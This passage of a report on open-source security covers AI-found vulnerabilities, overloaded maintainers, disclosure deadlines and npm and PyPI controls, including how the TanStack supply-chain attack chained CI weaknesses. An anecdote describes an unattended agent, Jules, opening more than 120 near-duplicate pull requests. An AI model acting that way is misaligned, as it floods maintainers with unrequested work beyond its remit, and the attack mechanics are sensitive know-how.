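A delay at this last step can be serious. *Brotli's "harmless" bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, describes a flaw in Google's Brotli compression library that OpenAI found and fixed in February 2026. Nobody marked it as a security problem, so the fix stayed in the repository and no release contained it until October, even though Brotli has an active owner and a huge number of users. Python, curl and Node.js were among the programs exposed for those eight months.

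Applying the pilot's methods to low-use software would take a lot of labor. The model in the extension test flagged 27% of what it examined. At that rate, 90,000 new packages a month would produce about 24,000 flagged ones. Spending an hour checking each would occupy about 150 full-time researchers, before any repairs. This is closer to an upper estimate, because agents can now do much of the checking, as they did in the audit of vibe-coded applications. But that would not help with repairs. A maintainer of Netty, another of the six projects, thinks that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

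### Found, reported and patched

Anthropic runs a larger programme. Since April 2026, its Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source groups access to a powerful model, Mythos, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, reports what it finds to their maintainers, and publishes a count for each stage of this work on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

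| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Examined by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check, so the stages are not a simple sequence. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, but they examined only about a sixth of the total. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

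Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result a staggering failure. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, and it should rise because many of the reports are recent and patches take time.

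Even so, the models are finding flaws far faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck, and it has not yet had the capacity to report some of the flaws it has confirmed. In October it responded by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans projects whose maintainers sign up. The service sends maintainers the model's reports unreviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*), which removes Anthropic's bottleneck by leaving the checking to them.

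Early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that reviewing these reports can be a lot of work. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had ruled on 25 of 34 published reports from the scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Cornelißen traced these numbers to a social media post that he could not see, so they are less certain than the dashboard's. People have also searched curl for flaws for decades, so a neglected program would probably yield more real ones.

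Programmes that do more work before contacting a maintainer seem to get a larger share of their findings fixed. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot led to fixes for 56% of its reports. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. The security company Trail of Bits sends code as well as reports. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) states that projects had merged 37 of the company's 64 pull requests by June 2026, although some of those added tests or features instead of fixing flaws. These efforts are much smaller than Anthropic's, and their organisers may have chosen unusually responsive projects, so the extra checking may explain only part of the difference in fix rates.

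### Who gets scanned

The six projects in the pilot were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All had received money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, and together they are downloaded more than 20 billion times a month. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes its targets as "widely used open-source software". OSS Scanner and Trail of Bits' programme cover only projects whose maintainers ask to join. More than 30 projects had joined the Trail of Bits programme by June.

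None of these programmes will reach plain-dates, because it isn't famous and Ana won't apply. Anthropic has sent reports to 680 projects, while npm alone has about 3.5 million packages, or roughly 5,000 for every project that received a report.

Choosing popular projects is sensible, and it also helps low-use software. If the clinic's site uses Express, a repair to Express protects the clinic too, as long as someone installs the new version. The repair doesn't fix the code that the clinic's developer or an agent wrote around Express.

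A company has the technical means to scan every small public package without being asked. The obstacle is handling the results, because an orphaned package has no owner, assessment procedure or release schedule. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) points out that when the company scans its own products, every finding "has a real owner", a procedure for assessing it and a monthly date for releasing the fix.

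### Too many reports

The projects that do have owners are struggling with the volume of reports. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws because too many of the reports were worthless AI output, according to LWN. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, hoped this would stop the worst reports, but wrote in early February that it might not make much difference.

The reports improved. By April, Zorz recounts, Stenberg said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more really good ones, almost all made with the help of AI. It is hard to tell how much of this came from ending the bounty and how much from better models. A maintainer's essay on frenck.dev, *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, credits the changed incentives with reducing the worst of the junk, but adds that good reports still need assessment,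 discussion, patches and releases.

curl therefore kept looking for ways to reduce the load. It took a break from security reports over the summer, and since 26 October it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where anyone can help with them and attackers can read them too.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, copied the break. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that the foundation's security team stopped work from 17 September to 6 October and that no emergency came up. The foundation still published 34 CVE records in September, its highest monthly total so far. Unpaid volunteers do most of this work.

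Small projects are much less used to handling this many reports. OpenSSF's technology chief estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, Axios reported in March. Some projects now receive hundreds at once. At the ImageMagick maintainer's rate of 30 to 60 minutes per report, reading 100 would take 50 to 100 hours, and an owner with a full-time job might reasonably give up.

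Code submissions have grown as well. In October, Zorz reported on the Linux Foundation's survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Those running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. These are estimates from memory, and the question combined poor work with AI-generated work, some of which is good. Those running the larger projects worried most about burnout, while people on smaller projects worried most about code quality. About a quarter of the projects had no method of checking AI-assisted code.

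GitHub has given projects several ways to limit submissions, including the cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open, and has promised a switch that turns pull requests off completely. *Respectful open source* (2026) accepts that turning them off relieves pressure but objects that a project then has no good way to learn about fixes people have made in their own copies. It proposes that GitHub show maintainers which copies contain a patch to the code they are working on. That could also help with abandoned projects, since a user could look for a repaired copy even if no maintainer was left to merge the fix.

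*To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 67 prominent projects and communities that have also written their own rules on AI-generated contributions. Some ban these contributions, some require people to disclose them and take responsibility for them, and others apply their usual quality standards to everyone. Such rules were still rare in early 2026, when the study found them in only 37 of the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub. Simple rules can work. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT warned agents that it would automatically close any pull request that ignored its template, and the agents complied before it had switched the automation on.

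In November ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, ended a programme that paid contributors. Gooding (2026), in *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, links the decision to the strain AI-generated code puts on maintainers. curl had been paying for reports and ESLint for contributions, and AI has made both much easier to produce. Money is now probably better spent on the time of people who can judge the work.

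### Less time to respond

Maintainers are also getting less time to deal with each report. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally give them 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other, instead of 90, before it publishes the details (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

Secrecy has become less reliable because if one model can find a flaw, an attacker with a similar model may find it too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's related argument that agents can work out an attack from public clues, such as the text of a fix, before most users have updated. Both are arguments for speed, but a volunteer who could not finish a fix in 90 days is unlikely to finish it in 30.

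IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's rules for maintainers who do not reply. Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. It will also start publishing serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, after a final 30 days.

For plain-dates, a coordinator might find Ana but could not release a corrected version for her. So publishing the flaw would alert the clinic's developer and attackers at the same time. Keeping it secret would protect the clinic only until someone else found it.

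### An address is not a reply

Anyone who wants to report a bug privately to a package's maintainers first needs a way to contact them. In *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries*, Tsakpinis and Pretschner (2026) looked for email addresses for 754,413 Python packages in April 2026. They found at least one valid address for 79.1% of the packages, which left about 158,000 without one. Among the top 0.1% of packages, ranked by how many other packages depend on them, 95.8% had a valid address.

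Tsakpinis and Pretschner conclude that maintainers are highly reachable. This is too optimistic, because they counted an email address as valid if its format was correct and its domain existed, without sending any messages. If a maintainer had closed an account with a large email provider, the address would still pass.

Developers of low-use software have replied much less often when researchers have tested them. In the 2025 test, only one of the 19 extension developers who received a report answered, whereas maintainers of widely used projects have acknowledged 71% of Anthropic's reports. The extension test is too small to give a general rate, but it suggests that many of the addresses on PyPI belong to people who no longer maintain their packages.

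Sending maintainers a finished fix instead of a bug report does not solve this shortage. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents, all from before August 2025. Projects merged 52.4% of them, closed 32.4% without merging and left the rest open. Of the 219 closed without merging, 38.8% received no explanation, and automated rules closed another 12.3% for inactivity. So about half of the rejections show no sign that anyone judged the fix to be bad. The repositories all had more than 100 stars, and pull requests to less popular ones presumably go unanswered more often.

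An agent may keep submitting fixes when nobody responds to them. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, an essay by an open-source developer, describes leaving an agent called Jules running on two small projects during a cruise. Nobody merged its first pull requests, so it opened new ones each day. The developer came home to more than 120, which contained about five different changes. Jules had found real problems, but none of its solutions was quite right.

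### Who may publish the repair

Suppose an AI model writes a correct fix for the endless loop in plain-dates. The finder can lawfully publish a repaired copy, because an open-source licence normally allows anyone to change the code and share the result. But the licence gives the finder no right to use Ana's npm account, and logging in without her permission would be unlawful in many countries, even to publish a good fix. That leaves the finder four options.

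| Who publishes the fix | What they need | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The finder, as a new package | A licence that allows copying | People who switch to the new package |
| Ben, inside calendar-kit | A licence that allows copying | People who update calendar-kit |
| A new maintainer of plain-dates | Control of the package, from Ana or npm | People who update plain-dates |
| npm itself | Staff to write or check the fix | People who update plain-dates |

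The last two would reach the most users, but those users would have to trust somebody they did not choose. The attacks on the Arch User Repository show what can happen when a collection hands over packages without checking the new maintainer. If npm published fixes itself, it would take on the work that Linux packagers do for thousands of packages, but in a registry of millions.

For plain-dates, Ben is the best choice. He can already publish calendar-kit, he knows how it uses dates, and its users already rely on him. Low use helps here because a package with one public dependent has only one other maintainer to contact. A finder who gets no answer from Ana could write to Ben privately before the deadline. This would not reach the maintainers of private projects that use plain-dates directly, and it would be impractical for a package with 3,000 dependents.

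A vibe-coded web application leaves fewer options for repair, since only its owner or hosting company is authorized to change the running copy. Even a well-meaning stranger who exploited a flaw like Moltbook's in order to fix it would be changing someone else's system without permission.

### Checking automatic patches

If nobody is available to merge fixes, an agent could write and publish them automatically. Someone would have to check its work, because a security fix can create new security problems. Rabbi and colleagues ran a scanner on the code before and after each of the 675 pull requests, and 104 of them (15.4%) added at least one new warning. The most common type of warning was for text-matching patterns that can take extremely long on certain inputs, which would freeze a program much like the flaw in plain-dates. Some of the warnings are false alarms and current agents are better,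 so the rate today may be well below 15%.

The scanner could reduce the human work. Suppose an automatic service patches 10,000 orphaned packages, and a person needs half an hour to examine each patch. Examining only the patches with new warnings would take 770 hours at the 2025 rate, instead of 5,000 hours for all of them, but it would miss any mistake the scanner cannot detect.

Many mistakes are of that kind. It is easy to test whether a malformed date still causes an endless loop, but harder to tell whether the new version prints every other date as before, especially if the package has no tests. Companies already worry about this when people write the fixes. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that in a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security, the most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%),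 ahead of lack of time (22%). The head of a company that helped pay for the survey wrote the article, but the worry is reasonable. A bad automatic patch to plain-dates could put the wrong appointment dates on the clinic's site, which might do more harm than a flaw that nobody had exploited.

Before releasing a fix, a patching service could run the tests of the programs that depend on the package. For plain-dates, it would run calendar-kit's tests, and Ben would at least learn from a failure that something had changed. The service could also release each patch as an optional version and leave the old version in place until someone had tried the new one.

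The service itself would need an auditor, since anyone who gained control of it could send harmful code to users of thousands of packages in one batch of updates.

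## Registry controls and whether they work for packages nobody watches

npm and PyPI are already in a similar position to that patching service. Both registries have added security controls quickly in the past few years, mostly after attacks on popular packages. A package like plain-dates needs controls that work without an owner to switch them on and without a crowd of users to notice when something goes wrong.

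### Logins and tokens

Two-factor login adds a second check, so a stolen password is not enough to publish. PyPI has required it for publishing since the start of 2024, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). An owner who left before then may never have set it up.

npm makes an exception for access tokens that skip the second check, and anyone who steals such a token can publish with it. GitHub has narrowed this exception in steps, which it announced in GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) and GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

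| Date | Change on npm |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | New publishing tokens require the second check unless the owner opts out, and tokens last at most 90 days |
| December 2025 | An older type of token stops working |
| July 2026 | Tokens that skip the second check can no longer add maintainers or change who has access |
| Around January 2027 | Those tokens will no longer be able to publish directly |

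GitHub originally planned for tokens to last seven days, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. Even 90 days suits an abandoned package well, because a token Ana left in a forgotten script would stop working within three months without anyone having to notice or act.

PyPI has a similar safeguard for old email addresses. When a web domain expires, whoever registers it next can receive mail sent to its old addresses, including password resets. PyPI (2025) reports that it now checks periodically for expired domains, which also protects owners who have stopped paying attention.

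Other protections work only if the owner responds. Since June 2026, npm has put "high-impact" accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, according to GitHub. This gives the real owner time to object. Ana's account would probably not count as high-impact, and even if it did, she would not see the warning.

### Publishing from a verified build

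Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. Ana would set npm to accept new versions of plain-dates from one automated process in her GitHub repository. Each time that process runs, GitHub confirms its identity and npm issues a token that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm in July 2025.

It is optional on both registries, so owners who have already left will not adopt it. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used it, about 7% of the total. More than 20% of the files uploaded that year came through it, so active projects seem to have adopted it more often than dormant ones.

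A build of this kind can also produce a provenance attestation, a signed record of where a package was built and from what source code. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included one. Attestations would have made the event-stream and XZ Utils attacks harder, because both relied on code that was missing from the public source. If users had required a verified build, the attackers would have had to put that code in the repository, where someone could have read it.

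A missing attestation can also be a warning sign. If a package has always come with one and its newest version doesn't, the owner's usual release process probably didn't produce that version. But a person or tool has to check for this, and a package last released before attestations existed has no earlier ones to compare against.

Since May 2026, npm owners have also been able to use staged publishing, where a maintainer approves each version before release. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), an owner can limit a trusted build so that it can only submit versions for approval. If Ana had set this up before leaving, a thief who controlled only her build process could not have released anything, but an honest helper could not have released a fix either.

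### Mini Shai-Hulud

In May 2026 attackers got past most of these controls at once. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the attack appears to be part of a campaign its makers call "Mini Shai-Hulud". The article cites the security company Socket, which says the campaign had been active on npm and PyPI since 29 April. The name refers to earlier npm worms. A worm is a program that spreads itself, in this case by stealing developers' credentials and using them to publish harmful versions of more packages.

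TanStack is a popular set of tools for building web applications. On 11 May, the attackers published 84 harmful versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They chained three known weaknesses, according to the vulnerability record as reproduced by Rapid7. An automated process in TanStack's repository ran code from an outsider's pull request. That code altered a cache of reusable files that the project's trusted release process later loaded. The attackers could then take the short-lived publishing credential from the build machine's memory.

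The attackers did not steal any npm password or stored token, and two-factor login was not involved (Security Boulevard, 2026). The packages had valid attestations because the pass belonged to TanStack's release process. This was reportedly the first npm worm whose packages had valid attestations.

TanStack had no alarm of its own and learned of the attack from an outsider, according to the project's account of the incident, quoted by devtake. The harmful files stayed available for hours because npm restricts the deletion of packages that others depend on.

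GitHub changed two defaults in June. Its standard tool for fetching a project's code now refuses to fetch outsiders' code in the situations that attackers most often exploit, and less trusted processes can no longer write to the shared cache. GitHub also applied the first change to older versions of the tool, so it should reach some repositories whose owners have stopped updating them.

Staged publishing might have stopped the TanStack attack, since 84 unexpected versions waiting for approval would have been hard to miss. It became generally available eleven days after the attack, and package owners still have to opt in.

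The other big change since then, npm's block on install scripts, limits the damage a harmful version can do once it is published. Almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran its code during installation, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026). But Gooding adds that neither this block nor trusted publishing stops an attacker who publishes through a maintainer's own legitimate process.

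### What an attestation leaves out

Suppose version 1.0.1 of plain-dates has an attestation that GitHub built it from the latest commit in Ana's repository. The attestation would be equally true whether that commit fixed the endless loop or added code that steals passwords. It identifies the source and the build process, but someone still has to read the code to find out what it does.

The TanStack records were also misleading because the attackers' code came in through the cache. Anyone who followed an attestation back to the repository would have found TanStack's ordinary source code. The signature was valid and the named process had run, but the record did not show that the process had loaded the cached code.

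For low-use software, the simpler case is probably more common. Someone who takes over a neglected package can connect it to a new repository, set up trusted publishing and produce accurate attestations for harmful code. Similarly, if an owner publishes a coding agent's faulty code without reading it, the attestation is still accurate and the two-factor login that approved the release is still valid, but neither records whether a person looked at the code.

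### Scanning every upload

GitHub announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (28 July 2026) that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm releases the package, blocks it or holds it for human review. The scan applies automatically to every publisher and does not depend on a package having users, which makes it the most promising of these controls for software that nobody watches.

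OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that GitHub has published no detection rate for npm's pre-publication scanning, so how much it catches is unknown. npm was already scanning every version in April, but only after publication. A GitHub engineer wrote then that hundreds of new packages a day contained malicious code, that a person confirmed each detection, and that wrongly flagging even 1% of packages would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily. If 1% is at least 200 releases, npm receives at least 20,000 versions a day.

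npm's typical five-minute delay doesn't show that the registry now blocks packages automatically. OpenSourceMalware argues that it must, because nobody could review detections by hand that quickly. But nearly all packages are harmless, so five minutes can be the typical delay even if the suspicious ones wait much longer for a reviewer.

Its predictions about what a quick scan will miss are more convincing. They include code that waits before doing anything and packages that rely only on sharing a name with a company's private component. Another prediction is that attackers will publish a clean first version and add the harmful code weeks later. That should be less of a problem if npm still scans every version, because the later version would be scanned too.

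The attacker behind the August 2026 campaign put about 790 harmful packages on npm within days of the announcement. GitHub had not said when the scanner would start, so it may not have been running yet, but if it was, it let hundreds of harmful packages through.

PyPI depends more on outside security researchers, who scan its packages and report malware through a priority channel. Reports from trusted researchers can trigger an automatic quarantine, which makes a project unavailable until an administrator reviews it. In 2025, PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day.

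Those times start when somebody reports a package, which may be long after the harmful upload. In spring 2026 attackers published malware in litellm, a Python package that developers install at least 15 million times a week. The first report came after 79 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 72 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times.

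If those downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 of them happened before the first report. A package with 100 downloads a week would take almost 12 years to reach that number. The comparison is crude because automated scanners can check a package before anyone downloads it.

Some harmful packages with few users have stayed available for months or years. heise online's *Infostealer for Windows, macOS and Linux found in ten packages on npm* describes ten password-stealing packages that appeared in early July 2025 and were still available on 28 October. Together they had 9,900 downloads, an average of about 60 a week each, which is below Staltz's threshold of 100. SecurityWeek's *136 NPM Packages Delivering Infostealers Downloaded 100,000 Times* covers the same ten and another 126 from a separate operation that began in August 2025. Arghire's *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates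 40,000 Downloads* (October 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight packages since August 2023.

These examples do not show how long a typical harmful package lasts, because packages that registries remove within minutes rarely make the news and nobody can count undiscovered ones.

### Waiting before installing

A waiting period makes a developer's tools ignore any version released in, say, the last three days. Most of these settings are optional. npm has had one since February 2026, but Robert notes that it is off by default. PyPI recommends a similar setting in pip and uv, the usual tools for installing Python packages. pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, waits 24 hours by default. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a routine update.

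Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* quotes GitHub as saying it chose three days because "it pushes you past the window where most of these attacks live". That is true of recent attacks on popular packages, but not of older attacks or of packages that hardly anyone uses.

| Harmful release | Time before removal or quarantine | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
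|---|---|---|
| arrayref (2026) | 86 minutes | Yes |
| litellm (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| telnyx, another Python package (2026) | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| TanStack packages (2026) | Hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils (2024) | 33 days | No |
| event-stream (2018) | 52 days | No |
| Ten little-used npm packages (2025) | Almost four months | No |

Waiting to install a new version only helps if someone or something examines it in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about litellm from worried users. If all its users had waited three days, those reports might not have come, leaving scanners and researchers to examine the release. Users of a very popular package are unlikely to all wait, since 40–50% of litellm's installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

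If an attacker published a harmful version of plain-dates, the clinic's developer could easily wait three days and then install the same code on the fourth, unless a scanner had caught it. A longer wait would not change that.

Waiting also delays repairs. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait, but only if they are identified as security updates. The Brotli fix wasn't marked as one, so it would have waited with the routine updates, though only for three days.

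In October 2026 GitHub launched a firewall that checks npm packages against a company's own rules before installation. These rules can cover a package's age, known malware, install scripts and attestations, among other things (The Hacker News, *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation*, 2026). A rule requiring attestations would block many neglected packages, but also many harmless ones. A similar rule on PyPI would have excluded 83% of the files uploaded in 2025. Zorz (2026), in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*, describes the firewall as a tool for enforcing enterprise policy, so a small clinic probably would not have it.

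### Publishing limits and archived projects

Limits on how much one account may publish are meant to stop floods. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that a single account published more than 150,000 bad packages in a few days. OpenSourceMalware describes a flood of the same size on npm. Any limit that applied there was too loose to prevent it. With a limit of 50 packages a day, one account would have needed more than eight years to publish that many.

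Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, as the August attacker did, and a limit on adoptions in the AUR would have the same weakness. No rate limit would stop a single harmful update to a forgotten package.

PyPI has a less obvious rule that helps abandoned packages more. A release of a Python package can include several files, such as builds for different operating systems, and owners used to be able to add files years later. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a harmful file to an old version that people trusted. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), the registry now refuses such additions. PyPI knows of no case where an attacker had done this. The rule protects every project without effort from its owner, though an attacker can still publish a new version.

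Owners can tell people that they have stopped maintaining a package. PyPI has let them archive projects since 2025, and npm lets them attach a warning. These labels are worth having, given what Miller and colleagues found about announced endings, but a ghost maintainer like Ana will never apply one.

### The controls compared

The last column of this table assumes a package with one absent owner and few users. Its entries would be the same whether a person or a coding agent wrote the code.

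| Control | Failure it addresses | In force by default? | Evidence | Value for such a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Stolen passwords | PyPI yes; npm yes, with exceptions for some tokens | Irrelevant in the TanStack attack | High if the owner set it up before leaving |
| Expiring tokens | Theft of old tokens | Yes on npm | No direct measurement | High, since it needs no action |
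| Trusted publishing | Theft of stored tokens | No | Over 20% of PyPI uploads in 2025; TanStack attackers stole the temporary pass | None unless the owner set it up |
| Staged publishing | Automated release of harmful versions | No | Too new to judge | Useful if already set up, but also blocks repairs |
| Provenance attestations | Packages built from hidden code | No | Valid on harmful TanStack packages | Low, since someone has to check them and read the source |
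| Scanning before release | Recognisable malware | Yes on npm | No published detection rate | Potentially the highest |
| Quarantine after reports | Malware that someone has noticed | Yes on PyPI | 92% of reports handled within a day | Low unless researchers scan the package |
| Waiting periods | Harmful versions that others find quickly | Only in some tools | Would have covered the fast discoveries of 2026 | Low without a scanner |
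| Publishing limits | Floods from one account | Too loose to stop the 2025 flood | Attackers use several accounts | Almost none |
| Closing old releases | Harmful files added to trusted versions | Yes on PyPI | No known abuse | Moderate |
| Archiving | Users who don't know the owner has left | No | Announced endings lead to more removals | None if the owner never does it |

Registries could make more use of a long gap before a release as a warning sign. New versions of busy packages are routine, but if plain-dates has had no release for three years, a new version is unusual. npm can already hold a suspicious package for manual review, and it could do the same for the first release after a long gap. Honest owners who came back would have to wait a day or so. Attackers could respond by taking over packages that had gone quiet only recently. Reviewers would need to know what to look for, but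 they would have far fewer packages to read than if they checked everything.

### Who pays for the checking

PyPI has very few people to review packages manually. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that one full-time engineer handles safety there, with help from a handful of volunteer administrators and outsiders who report problems. That engineer's post and a related one depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security.

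In 2025, PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports, over 500 requests about the ownership of names and 2,221 requests from people locked out of their accounts, or about 19 cases per working day. The account requests need care, because an impostor could use one to take over an absent owner's package. The backlog of name requests had once reached nine months, but PyPI cleared it by December.

The same small team has to deal with a growing number of new PyPI projects. People created more than 130,000 in 2025, or about 360 a day, and by April 2026 PyPI was reporting 700 to 800 a day. Some of these may be spam that PyPI later deletes, and PyPI does not say how many came from coding agents.

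Storage is a smaller worry. PyPI holds roughly 36 terabytes of live package files, which would fit on a few large disks in a single server. Delivering them is much more expensive, since the registry transferred 1.92 exabytes (1.92 million terabytes) in 2025, but the network company Fastly donates infrastructure for it. Manually checking each of the 3.9 million files uploaded in 2025 for one minute would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 people working full time for a year, and a minute is not enough to find well-hidden malware.

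### Where maintenance support does the most good

Money could instead go to the maintainers. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* tries to work out which PyPI packages would benefit the rest of the registry most if someone looked after them better. It gives each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on recent activity in its repository, and then calculates:

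impact = change in maintenance score × number of packages affected

The second number counts the package itself and every package that depends on it, directly or indirectly. If plain-dates were on PyPI with a score of 0, and calendar-kit were its only dependent, raising its score to 10 would have an impact of 10 × 2 = 20. Raising the score of a package that affects 50,000 others from 4 to 10 would have an impact of about 300,000, or 15,000 times as much.

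The researchers applied this to 718,750 packages, first raising every score to 10 and then lowering every score to 0. About 80% of the possible improvement and 82% of the possible damage came from 730 packages, or 0.1%. The researchers counted a single maintainer for 42.6% of these 730 packages, and only a third had a donation link.

Existing support does not match this pattern closely. Tidelift fully supports 277 packages, which account for 23% of the possible improvement. The 20,433 packages whose owners have received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors account for 28%. The researchers don't conclude that these schemes fail, because donors may have aims other than improving the whole registry.

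On this model, there is almost no reason to support little-used packages one by one. The other 718,020 packages share the remaining 20% of the possible improvement, so an average package among the 730 accounts for about 3,900 times as much improvement as an average package outside that group. Supporting the 730 would still benefit low-use software, because much of it presumably depends on them.

However, the model counts only packages on PyPI when it measures a package's importance, so a hospital's booking system that depends on an obscure package adds nothing. It also measures maintenance by activity over the past 90 days, so a finished package that needs no work scores 0 and appears to have the most room for improvement. The researchers use the scores of 0 and 10 as limits for comparing packages and do not predict that any amount of money would move a real package from 0 to 10.

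Even so, better measurements would probably not make it affordable to support each package individually. Paying someone $50 a year to spend an hour on each of the other 718,020 packages would cost about $36 million, nearly three times the $12.5 million that GitHub and its partners have committed to open-source security. The same money would pay for a great deal of scanning and for many people to review what the scanners flag. A funder who cares about low-use software would probably do better to pay for scanning and review, and to make direct grants only when somebody finds an obscure package that serves an important purpose.

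## Who is legally responsible: the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Grants for maintenance are voluntary, and most free software is maintained voluntarily. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, requires anyone who supplies software or connected devices commercially in the EU to maintain them. Its definitions do not depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

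| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no duties yet for software makers |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess some products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report attacks on their products |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else |

These dates have not moved. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its reporting platform on 11 September, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (updated October 2026). The reporting rules may still change. On 21 October, national governments agreed a position on simplifying them, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to settle a final text with the European Parliament.

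The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Sources differ on whether it has been formally adopted. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), describes it as adopted, while the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu describes it as an approved draft that must be translated before formal adoption.

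### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. Someone who has a coding agent write an app and then sells it is the manufacturer, even if they have never read the code. The company that supplied the agent does not seem to be the app's manufacturer, since it does not market the app.

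The Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free app can still count if its owner uses it to sell other services, or if people have to hand over personal data that the owner uses for advertising. The Act sets no minimum number of users, so it covers even a browser extension with 30 paying customers.

The software also has to run on the user's side. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance says the Act covers phone apps and browser extensions but generally excludes web applications that people use only through a browser. If a phone app cannot work without its developer's server, the software on that server is part of the product.

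This distinction leaves out much of the software with the worst known flaws, because most of the vibe-coded web applications that Deng and colleagues audited would probably fall outside the Act. The extensions that Carlini and colleagues tested would fall under the Act if their owners supplied them commercially.

### What a manufacturer must do

From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks before selling it and design the product to address them. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, have secure default settings and block unauthorized access to its data. Most manufacturers can carry out the assessment themselves, but as of late July 2026 the EU had not listed any technical standard that would let a manufacturer presume its product complies, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official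 Guidance* (2026).

After release, the manufacturer must test the product regularly and repair vulnerabilities "without delay" throughout a support period. The support period lasts at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years.

The Act requires a manufacturer that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users, so one that left without telling anyone, as Ana did, would break the law. Manufacturers must also give users a contact point that is not solely automated, so having only an AI agent answer the email would not be enough.

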